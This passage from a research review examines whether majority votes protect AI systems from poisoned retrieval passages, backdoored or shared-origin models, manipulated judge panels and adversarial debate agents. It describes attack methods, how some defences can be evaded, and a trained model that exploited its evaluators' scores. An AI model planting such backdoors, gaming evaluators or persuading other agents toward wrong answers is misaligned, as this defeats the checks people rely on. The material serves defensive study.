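| Isolation with five passages, plus better retrieval | 25.6% | 6× |
| Isolation with ten passages, plus better retrieval | 21.3% | 11× |

The malicious passage was among the top five for 76.8% of questions and among the top ten for 84.6%. If the attack could succeed only in those cases, the malicious passage won the vote about half the time against four other passages and 37% of the time against nine. A single vote should lose whenever two genuine passages agree, so for many questions, either fewer than two genuine passages must have led to the same answer or the system must have failed to recognise matching answers. Zhang and colleagues had also found that relevant passages were scarce.

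Even so, isolation with ten passages reduced the attack's success rate more than enlarging the collection did. When Qian increased the collection from 100,000 passages to 21 million without isolation, the success rate fell from 59.8% to 41.5%. This drop was larger than the one Zou and colleagues saw, probably because Qian planted one passage per question and they planted five.

Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as usual to answer, while Quan, Gao and colleagues measured five to seven times in *RAGSentinel* (2026). Xiang and colleagues point out that reading one passage is much faster than reading ten together, so ten separate readings needn't take ten times as long as one combined reading.

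### Newer defences and weaker guarantees

Several later defences avoid generating an answer for every passage. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, criticise answer voting for assuming that each good document is sufficient alone, that the retriever finds enough of them, and that the operator has the computing power for the extra work. Their RAGPart moves the partitioning to the search stage. It cuts every document into fragments, converts each fragment into the list of numbers used for searching, and averages those lists within different combinations of fragments. Each combination produces its own ranking, and the documents that appear in the most rankings go to the model.

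RAGPart aims to stop an adversary who makes an irrelevant document rank highly by adding a few carefully chosen words. Averaging dilutes those words with the rest of the document. Averaging should help less against a false article that is relevant throughout, since every fragment would match the question.

The vote in RAGPart also lacks the usual guarantee. Suppose the system cuts a document into five fragments and combines them in pairs. A corrupted fragment appears in four of the ten pairs. If the system selected only one document, a document that ranked first in four lists could not beat one that ranked first in the other six. But a system that selects the five most frequent documents may well include one that appears in four lists. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that selecting a single document would restore the guarantee but make the system much less useful.

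PRA-RAG (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every possible group of a fixed size from the retrieved passages. For example, eight passages taken three at a time give 56 groups. The system converts each group into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. It finds the smallest ball, centred on one of these points, that contains more than half of them, then gives the model a weighted average of the passages in the group at the ball's centre.

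The method requires a majority of groups to contain no corrupted passage, which is stricter than requiring a majority of clean passages. With eight passages in groups of three, one corrupted passage leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20, which is less than a majority. With 16 passages the method tolerates three corrupted ones, and as the number of passages grows, the share it can tolerate approaches 21%. A corrupted passage that appears in many groups can affect all of them, whereas in RobustRAG it affects only one.

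PRA-RAG, by Tan and colleagues, certifies the maximum angle by which corrupted passages can move the combined representation, but it does not certify the answer. In the main experiments, the average certified bound under attack ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians. At 1.57 radians, or 90 degrees, the standard measure of similarity between two texts is zero, so many of these bounds would permit a complete change of meaning. The measured results were much better than the guarantee. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 46% of the time without a defence, 9% with RobustRAG and 1% with PRA-RAG. On HotpotQA, PRA-RAG also stopped more attacks than RobustRAG, but it answered only 37% of the questions correctly under attack, compared with 56% for RobustRAG.

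RAGSentinel filters passages before the model reads the remaining ones together. A second, smaller model processes the question with and without each passage, and the system records how the passage changes that model's internal state. It then finds the geometric median of these changes, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and discards passages whose changes lie far from it. Quan and colleagues prove that this leaves only genuine passages if three conditions hold: genuine passages are in the majority, they have similar effects on the internal state, and every corrupted passage has a clearly different effect. A defender cannot verify the last two conditions without already knowing which passages are corrupted.

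Under this theorem, protection also weakens well before corrupted passages reach one half. With k passages, of which k′ are corrupted, the proof allows the median to move by up to

k/(k − 2k′)

times the spread of the genuine passages. For ten passages, that factor is 1.25 with one corrupted passage and 5 with four. In tests with PoisonedRAG, the attack of Zou and colleagues, it succeeded on fewer than 14% of questions with up to two corrupted passages in ten. With about four, the system gave the adversary's answer more often than the correct one.

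### The assumed number of corrupted inputs

Every certificate described here assumes an upper limit on the number of corrupted inputs, and none can show that the limit holds. The ensemble's certificate applies if an adversary changed at most 199 examples, and RobustRAG's main results apply if one passage in ten is corrupted. If inputs are as easy to forge as identities are in a Sybil attack, an adversary can exceed the limit.

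Xiang and colleagues justify their limit by arguing that an adversary is unlikely to capture all the top results of a trusted search engine. This is plausible for popular subjects on the web, but less so for a document collection that anyone can edit, where Zou and colleagues' planted texts took up nearly all the top results. Isolation therefore still needs a retriever, an editor or some other check that keeps most corrupted passages out.

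When most of the passages are corrupted, a defence can work only if it uses something besides the vote. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) tested this case by giving Google's Gemini four malicious passages for every genuine one. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 89% of the time without a defence and 69% with RobustRAG. The rate fell to 24% with Discern-and-Answer, which looks for contradictions between passages, and to 2% with RAGDefender, the paper's own method.

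RAGDefender relies on planted passages resembling one another, since the adversary wrote them all to support the same answer. For simple questions, it sorts the passages into two clusters and identifies the most distinctive words in the whole set. If more than half of the passages contain most of those words, it treats the larger cluster as the likely malicious one. Otherwise, it picks the smaller one. It then removes about as many passages as that cluster contains, choosing those with the closest matches elsewhere in the set.

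The method can thus favor a minority of the passages, which a vote never does, but it comes with no guarantee. An adversary might vary the planted passages more, and genuine passages can also resemble one another, such as when several news sites reprint the same press release. The method also works only if the retriever has found at least one genuine passage.

### Questions that need several passages

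Isolation works poorly when no single passage contains the answer. Suppose a user asks which of two novelists was born first, and each birth date is in a different article. A model that reads the articles separately has to answer "I don't know" each time, even if neither article is corrupted.

Quan and colleagues' comparison shows how much this can reduce accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of three models without any attack, first when they read ten passages together and then with RobustRAG. HotpotQA has many questions of this kind.

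| Model | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 71% → 64% | 82% → 87% | 73% → 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% → 67% | 86% → 79% | 76% → 55% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69% → 63% | 77% → 76% | 71% → 55% |

RobustRAG lost 16 to 21 percentage points on HotpotQA, more than on either of the other sets. With one malicious passage from PoisonedRAG, the attack also succeeded more often there, on 23% to 34% of questions compared with 3% to 18% on the other two sets. This is probably because the adversary writes a passage that answers the question by itself, and when genuine passages can't do the same, fewer votes go against it.

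Larger groups help only if the necessary passages end up together. If a system randomly divides ten passages into pairs, two particular passages share a group one time in nine. With groups of five, the chance rises to four in nine, but one corrupted passage can tie the vote because there are only two groups. Xiang and colleagues also found that as groups grew, accuracy without an attack mostly improved but guaranteed accuracy fell.

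They suggest breaking a complex question into simpler ones and holding a separate vote on each. For the two novelists, the system would determine each birth date from a separate set of passages and then compare the dates. This might recover much of the lost accuracy, though they have not tested it. It would also give the adversary more than one target, since a false date for either novelist could reverse the answer.

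## What if the models that vote share the same flaw?

Adding honest models to a majority vote makes it safer only if the models fail on different inputs. In Levine and Feizi's ensemble, each model trained on its own part of the data, so one corrupted example could affect only one model. A developer who assembles a panel from existing models doesn't get this separation, because companies train on much of the same public text and some models are derived from others. A single flaw can therefore affect several models on the panel.

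### Condorcet's theorem and a common flaw

The classic argument for adding voters is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In it, a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, and voters err independently, so one voter's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches 100%. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

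Suppose that five models each fail on 10% of inputs, independently. The majority is wrong when three or more fail, which has a probability of

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. Now suppose that each model still fails on 10% of inputs, but that on 2% of inputs a common flaw makes them all fail together.

| Models | Majority wrong, all failures independent | Majority wrong, with the common flaw |
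|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 2.0% |

Adding voters removes the models' independent errors but leaves the 2% they share. An adversary who knows which inputs set off the shared flaw can make the majority wrong every time, as with a backdoor's trigger.

### How often do language models fail together?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%. This does not prove that the models' errors have a common origin, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but the agreement makes a vote less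 reliable either way. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even across companies and architectures.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

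κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities the models give to each option, and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. With two options per question, independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. κ rose with the models' accuracy.

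A correlation between errors can be converted into an equivalent number of independent voters. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation of ρ, the voters are worth

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, in the sense that averaging them reduces random error by the same amount. However many voters join, this number stays below 1/ρ.

Several 2026 studies measured ρ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli asked models whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim asked them which of two responses was better. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* covers rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* covers forecasts. The last figure in the table comes from applying the formula to the reported correlation.

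| Study | Voters | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 estimates from small models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 |

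Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Models' errors can also be correlated. A majority vote of Kohli's nine models was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, while independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Shared difficulty, measured by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each item, explained only 7% of the gap between 72% and 94%, or 14% with a finer grouping. The study counted the human majority's answer as correct even where people were divided, so some of the models' errors are debatable.

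Having different developers is weak evidence that two models are independent. On one of their datasets, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three models from Google. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Google model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did.

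Mixing strong and weak models does make a panel more independent. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of voters from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models in the table. On a second dataset, where the leading models were not much more accurate than the small ones, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

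Pairwise correlations also don't show how often the majority is wrong or whether all the models fail together. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions and each gets two wrong. In one panel, A and B fail on the first question, A and C on the second, B and C on the third, and nobody on the fourth. In another, all three fail on the first question, and each fails alone on one of the others. In both panels, every pair of models has an error correlation of zero. But the majority is wrong on three questions in the first panel and one in the second, and only the second panel has a question that every model gets wrong.

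Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses β for the rate at which all models fail on the same question. Neither a vote nor a system that picks one model for each question can be right more often than 1 − β. On a mathematics test, all 67 models Chen tried failed on the same 17 of 330 questions (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%.

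Actual votes can fall far below this ceiling. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

These figures all describe ordinary mistakes, so they do not measure how often models share a planted flaw. They still matter for dilution because when uncorrupted models make the same mistake, an adversary needs to corrupt fewer models for a wrong answer to win the vote.

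### Where common failures come from

The most obvious source of a shared flaw is shared training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that companies train on overlapping public text, and cites a study in which nine models from several companies made broadly the same coding errors. This is only indirect evidence that the data is responsible, because the companies also use similar methods. An attacker could in principle plant a shared flaw too. Souly and colleagues needed only a few hundred documents to plant their gibberish backdoor at every model size, and such documents could corrupt several companies' models if each company collected them. No study described here has tested this across companies.

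Models can also share a flaw more directly, by being built on the same base model. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Fine-tuning such models on clean data may not remove a flaw they inherited. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after clean training on an unrelated task, while the model's accuracy on that task was normal. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that simple backdoors lost most or all of their effect under such training, but one designed to last kept nearly all of it.

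Models can also inherit flaws through distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. Subliminal learning is one example, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that it can also pass on traits related to the teacher's. The risk may depend on the training method, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) showed that some backdoors in image classifiers pass from teacher to student even when the distillation uses only clean images. Three students of one teacher may therefore all have the same flaw.

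Models with no planted flaw can still fail together if one adversarial input works on all of them. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 380 pairs of open models and found that jailbreaks transferred more easily between models with similar internal representations.

### When a majority descends from one model

Suppose a panel has eleven voters, and different teams built eight of them by fine-tuning the same open base model on clean data. Nobody tampered with the fine-tuning, so a developer might count all eleven as clean. But an adversary could control the vote by putting a backdoor in the base model alone. If the backdoor survives fine-tuning, the eight descendants can give the same wrong answer to a prompt with the trigger and outvote the other three.

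The outcome of the vote depends on how well the backdoor survives in each model. If all eleven voters descend from the corrupted base model and each responds to the trigger 40% of the time, independently, the majority gives the adversary's answer about 25% of the time. If each responds 60% of the time, the figure rises to 75%. Adding more descendants moves the figure towards zero in the first case and towards 100% in the second, so by Condorcet's theorem, adding voters helps the adversary when each model's response rate is above one half.

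When voting models share a flaw, the situation resembles a Sybil attack, in which one corrupted source appears under several names. The breakdown point of a vote should therefore be measured in independent origins as well as in voters. If a panel has equal numbers of voters from five unrelated base models, an adversary has to corrupt three of the base models to be sure of a majority. Fine-tuning ten more voters from each base model would not change that number.

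### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a combining rule that can return no answer. The rule is designed for harms that nobody can reliably find by inspecting an output, such as a message hidden in an image or a subtle vulnerability in a long program.

The method takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without needing to know which. A model is safe for a given prompt if it very rarely produces an unsafe output. The system must also be able to calculate the probability that each model gives to any output. For a language model, it can do this by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens.

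In each round, the system picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It looks up the probability that every model gives to this output and accepts the output with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities)/(average of all k probabilities).

If it rejects the output, it starts another round. After R rejections it abstains.

For example, suppose k is 3 and s is 2. If the three models assign probabilities of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 to an output, the system divides the average of the two lowest (0.009) by the average of all three (0.010) and accepts the output with 90% probability. If a backdoored model assigns a probability of 0.3 to an output and the other two assign one in a million, the chance of acceptance is about 1 in 100,000.

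The proof of safety is short. The chance of drawing an output in any round is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance leaves the average of the s smallest, which cannot exceed the average over the s safe models. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs and at most R rounds gives

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

If the safe models produce an unsafe output once in a million attempts and R is 10, the system produces one at most once in 100,000, whatever the other models do. This bound is per prompt, so the risk accumulates over many uses.

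A majority vote needs answers that match, which suits multiple-choice questions better than essays or programs. It also fails once an adversary controls a majority. Suppose three of five models share a backdoor. The vote gives the adversary's answer, but consensus sampling with s set to 2 almost always abstains, because the two safe models give the harmful output almost no probability and the three backdoored models give a safe output almost none. If the developer had wrongly assumed three safe models and set s to 3, the system could accept the harmful output more than half the time it drew it. If all five models share the flaw, the bound is R times a high risk, which guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models.

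Useful answers require the safe models to overlap, meaning that they give substantial probability to the same outputs. The overlap Δ is the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability that any safe model gives. If a majority of the models are safe, the chance of abstaining is at most

(1 − Δ/s)^R.

With two safe models out of three and a 20% overlap, this is 0.9^R, which is 35% for 10 rounds and 1% for 44. Allowing 44 rounds also raises the risk bound to 44 times the safe models' average risk.

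Overlap tends to be small for long outputs. Suppose two models are identical except that one chooses a certain punctuation style 60% of the time and the other 40%. Their overlap is 80% if the choice comes up once, 37% if it comes up 20 times and about 4% if it comes up 100 times. Real models often keep to a style once they start, which slows the decline. But Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which even models trained by the same method overlapped very little on long texts, and they call this a crucial limitation. Short factual answers and yes-or-no decisions are more promising.

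The researchers suggest increasing overlap by having a small, trusted model write the answer using short hints from larger ones. A developer could also use models with similar training, but this makes a shared flaw more likely. The method works best with models that agree closely on acceptable outputs and fail independently, and the measurements above suggest that such models may be hard to find.

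Kalai and colleagues' main demonstration avoided this difficulty. It used 30 prompts and three image sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in every image. Picking a source at random would produce such an image one time in three. Consensus sampling never produced one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. But the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, and the unsafe source gave its own images a probability of 1, which made them easy to detect. The researchers call the experiment a sanity check.

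*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a later variant that sometimes returns a stored candidate when the original method would abstain. This makes the system more useful, but Kalai and colleagues' bound does not cover candidates that their rule has rejected.

### Panels of model judges

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, and some use a panel to reduce the influence of any one judge. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues made the original case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). Their panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost.

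Later results are less encouraging about adding judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) estimates that a panel of 32 was equivalent to about two independent voters. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. A small judge's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026). Choosing the panel's members carefully is more effective. When Li and colleagues replaced at most two strong but redundant judges in panels of five or seven with lower-ranked ones, diversity rose by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

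Judge models also tend to approve errors that they share with the model they are judging. Goel and colleagues found that nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that correlation reflected the better models' accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Training can turn a small bias shared by judge models into a much larger flaw in the trained model. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models to answer short questions or say "I don't know", and rewarded the answers that a judge accepted. The judges came from different companies, but all were slightly less confident in correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic, and at a strict threshold they rejected most of these answers. Models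 trained with a single judge then answered "I don't know" for 53% to 98% of the former capitals they had known. With a majority vote of five judges, the two models did so for 85% and 95%.

Mixed panels seem to resist deliberate manipulation better than single judges. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) reports that text written to manipulate the grade succeeded up to 74% of the time against single judges, but only 10% to 19% of the time against panels of seven. The paper names only five models, so it is unclear which models made up these panels. Majority voting alone may not explain the improvement. If each of seven judges independently fell for an attack half the time, the majority would also fall for it half the time. The panels also required 60% agreement, or five votes out of seven, which would cut the rate to 23% in the same example.

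A panel's advantage over a single judge depends on how often an attack that fools one judge fails against the others. Maloyan and Namiot found that 51% to 63% of successful attacks transferred to other models. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports lower figures. Exploits that models learned against one judge only partly fooled a judge from another family, and in some cases hardly fooled it at all.

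An adversary, or an ordinary training process, can also optimise against the whole panel. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on the average score from four different evaluators. Its accuracy in mathematics improved at first, but with longer training the score kept rising while accuracy fell. Adding evaluators made the reward smoother but did not stop the model from exploiting it.

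When a panel's judges appear likely to share a blind spot, the system proposed in *JuryProbe* (2026) uses evidence from outside the panel to verify the factual claims they accepted. This takes more resources than another vote, but it can catch an error that every judge missed.

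## Do honest agents outvote a dishonest one when they talk?

In a multi-agent discussion, each agent typically answers alone first. The agents then read each other's answers and reasoning and revise their own answers over several rounds before a final majority vote. A dishonest agent can therefore change many votes besides its own and do more damage than in a vote without discussion.

Suppose ten honest agents and one adversary choose between two answers, and each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. If they vote without talking, the correct answer wins when at least six honest agents are right, which happens about 97% of the time. If they talk first and the adversary's argument lowers each honest agent's accuracy to 40%, that falls to 17%. With 100 honest agents it would be about 2%, in line with Condorcet's theorem, so adding honest agents helps only if most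 of them resist the argument.

### The classical limit on faulty parties

Long before language models existed, computer scientists worked out how many faulty parties a group can tolerate. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine a commander who orders several lieutenants to attack or retreat. The commander and any of the lieutenants may be traitors who tell different people different things. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the commander's.

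Three parties cannot tolerate one traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. The commander may be loyal, so Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who was told to retreat has to retreat, so a traitorous commander can make one attack and the other retreat.

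With four parties, a commander and three lieutenants, each lieutenant can pass the order on to the other two and then follow the majority of the three versions received. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant receives the true order twice, from the commander and from the other loyal lieutenant, and a false one at most once. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard, so they end up with the same three orders and follow the same majority.

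In general, n parties can tolerate f traitors only if n is at least 3f + 1. If 3f parties were enough, three generals could each simulate f of them and so tolerate one traitor, which is impossible. Fewer parties are needed if they sign their messages with signatures nobody can forge, because a lieutenant then can't misreport an order. Pease, Shostak and Lamport found in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that 2f + 1 parties are then enough.

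These limits do not transfer directly to language models, because they assume that loyal parties follow the procedure exactly. A loyal lieutenant who receives two orders to attack and one to retreat will attack, however well someone argues for retreating. An honest language model may be persuaded, which adds a faulty member to the group. The limits also concern agreement rather than truth, so honest parties that share a mistake can satisfy both conditions and still be wrong. The requirement for 3f + 1 parties comes from the adversary's ability to tell different parties different things. In most experiments with language models, every agent sees the same messages, so the adversary cannot do this and the honest agents' task is easier in that respect.

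### Language models on agreement tasks

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) gave each language model agent in a group a number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of the assigned numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any particular number, and every agent saw all the proposals. Without an adversary, only 41.6% of 600 runs reached a valid agreement within 50 rounds. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Merely telling agents that adversaries might be present lowered the rate from 75.4% to 59.1% for Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models tested.

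The researchers then added one to four adversaries to eight honest agents. The classical limit allows up to three. Agreement became even rarer, mostly because the groups ran out of time. They seldom settled on an invalid number.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested a standard remedy on a similar game with 15 honest agents, all running a small Llama model. The classical limit would allow seven adversaries. Over ten runs per setting, the honest agents agreed 70% of the time with no adversaries, 10% with two and 30% with four. The researchers then had a program discard the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them, removing as many from each end as there were adversaries. Agreement rose to 100% with both two and four adversaries. It was also 100% when the program assumed six adversaries but there were none, two or four.

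Like a median, this filter limits the influence of extreme values. But the adversaries had instructions to push towards the extremes and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that an adversary could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest range. The method also needs another way of scoring written arguments, because a program can't sort them from lowest to highest.

### One adversary in a discussion

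In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with written arguments. Three copies of a model answered multiple-choice questions over three rounds, and one copy had instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer. The table shows how the majority vote's accuracy changed from the first round to the last, in percentage points.

| Model | Common misconceptions | General knowledge | Medicine | Law |
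|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |

The adversary already voted for the wrong answer in the first round, so these changes come from the discussion, not from its own vote. For every model except GPT-4o, the other agents agreed with the adversary more often by the end. The honest GPT-4o agents agreed with the adversary less often, even though it was also GPT-4o. But when the adversary wrote several arguments and used the one that a second model rated most convincing, the 2.6-point gain on common misconceptions became a 5-point loss.

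Extending the discussion to nine rounds did not help, because agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not switch back. Warning the honest agents about a possible adversary helped some models but not others. All five models are now old, so the size of these losses is weak evidence about current ones.

### Mistakes that spread without an adversary

An honest but mistaken agent can also mislead a group. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had groups of three agents hold two rounds of discussion with no adversary. The table compares majority-vote accuracy before and after the discussion for some of these groups. Mistral was the weakest of the three models and GPT-4o-mini the strongest.

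| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

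Replacing one Llama agent with the weaker Mistral roughly doubled the loss from discussion, although the two remaining Llama agents could have outvoted it. The group with one of each model improved on two of the three tests, so a weak member did not always do harm. Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error.

One explanation is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with others at the expense of accuracy. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) studied groups whose agents disagreed at first, with at least one of them right, and measured how often the group failed to end with every agent right. On common-sense questions, the failure rate was 82% for two Qwen agents and 43% for three. For Llama agents, it was 86% and 49%. A third agent may make a group more resilient, but the comparison is not quite fair, because a group of three can start with two agents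 right, while a disagreeing pair can start with at most one.

Yao and colleagues also instructed agents to be more or less agreeable. Groups did worst when every agent was highly agreeable and best when they combined agreeable and independent agents. Agents need some willingness to change their answers for discussion to correct a mistake.

Whether conformity helps depends on whether the majority starts out right. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) studied teams of three or four agents solving logic puzzles in which they had to work out who was lying. Majority pressure discouraged agents from correcting errors independently, but effective teams overturned wrong majorities. The agents' reasoning ability and the team's diversity mattered most. Changing the order of discussion or showing agents each other's confidence made little difference.

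Discussion lowers accuracy when it overturns a correct majority and raises it when it corrects a wrong one. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) count these cases separately in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. The table shows their results for three copies of GLM-4.6, a Chinese open model, on 200 questions.

| Before discussion | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
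| Majority right (152 questions) | 146 | 6 |
| Majority wrong (48 questions) | 5 | 43 |

Accuracy barely changed, from 76.0% to 75.5%, but the discussion reversed the outcome on 11 questions. It overturned 4% of the right majorities and corrected 10% of the wrong ones. There were three times as many right majorities as wrong ones, so the two effects almost cancelled out.

Models differed greatly in how often discussion overturned a correct majority. The rate was 2.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 47.6% for one Qwen model. Claude and Llama revised their answers about equally often, so the frequency of revision is a poor guide to the risk. The risk depends on whether agents move toward the right answer or away from it.

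### Committed minorities

Some group decisions, such as what to call a new object, have no right answer, and people benefit only from matching each other. In these cases, a minority that never gives way can change the whole group's convention. Centola, Becker and colleagues tested this on 194 people in ten online groups (*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018). In each round, randomly paired participants named a picture of a face, earning money if their names matched and losing some if they didn't. Once everyone in a group used the same name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one.

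The old name survived in the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members (21% at most). In the five groups where they made up 25% or more, at least 72% of the other members adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

We can see how so few people can tip a group in a simple model where each person uses whichever name was more common in their last 12 meetings. If 25% of the group always uses the new name and nobody else does yet, a person has about a 1.4% chance at any moment of having heard the new name in at least seven of those meetings, which is enough to make them switch. If the minority is 15%, the chance is about 0.07%. Everyone who switches makes the new name more common for others, so a large enough minority can start a cascade, while converts to a smaller one tend to switch back.

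The share of committed members matters here, not their number. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, the critical share hardly changed between populations of 20 and 100,000. Adding ordinary members can therefore protect the old convention, if they follow it, by diluting the committed minority below the critical share. But the researchers stress that the critical share is not always 25%. In their model, it is smaller when people remember fewer meetings.

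*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) repeated the experiment with language models, which chose between the letters Q and M. One letter was usually "stronger", meaning a group starting without a convention was more likely to settle on it. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn each convention.

| Model | Group size | To overturn the weaker letter | To overturn the stronger letter |
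|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

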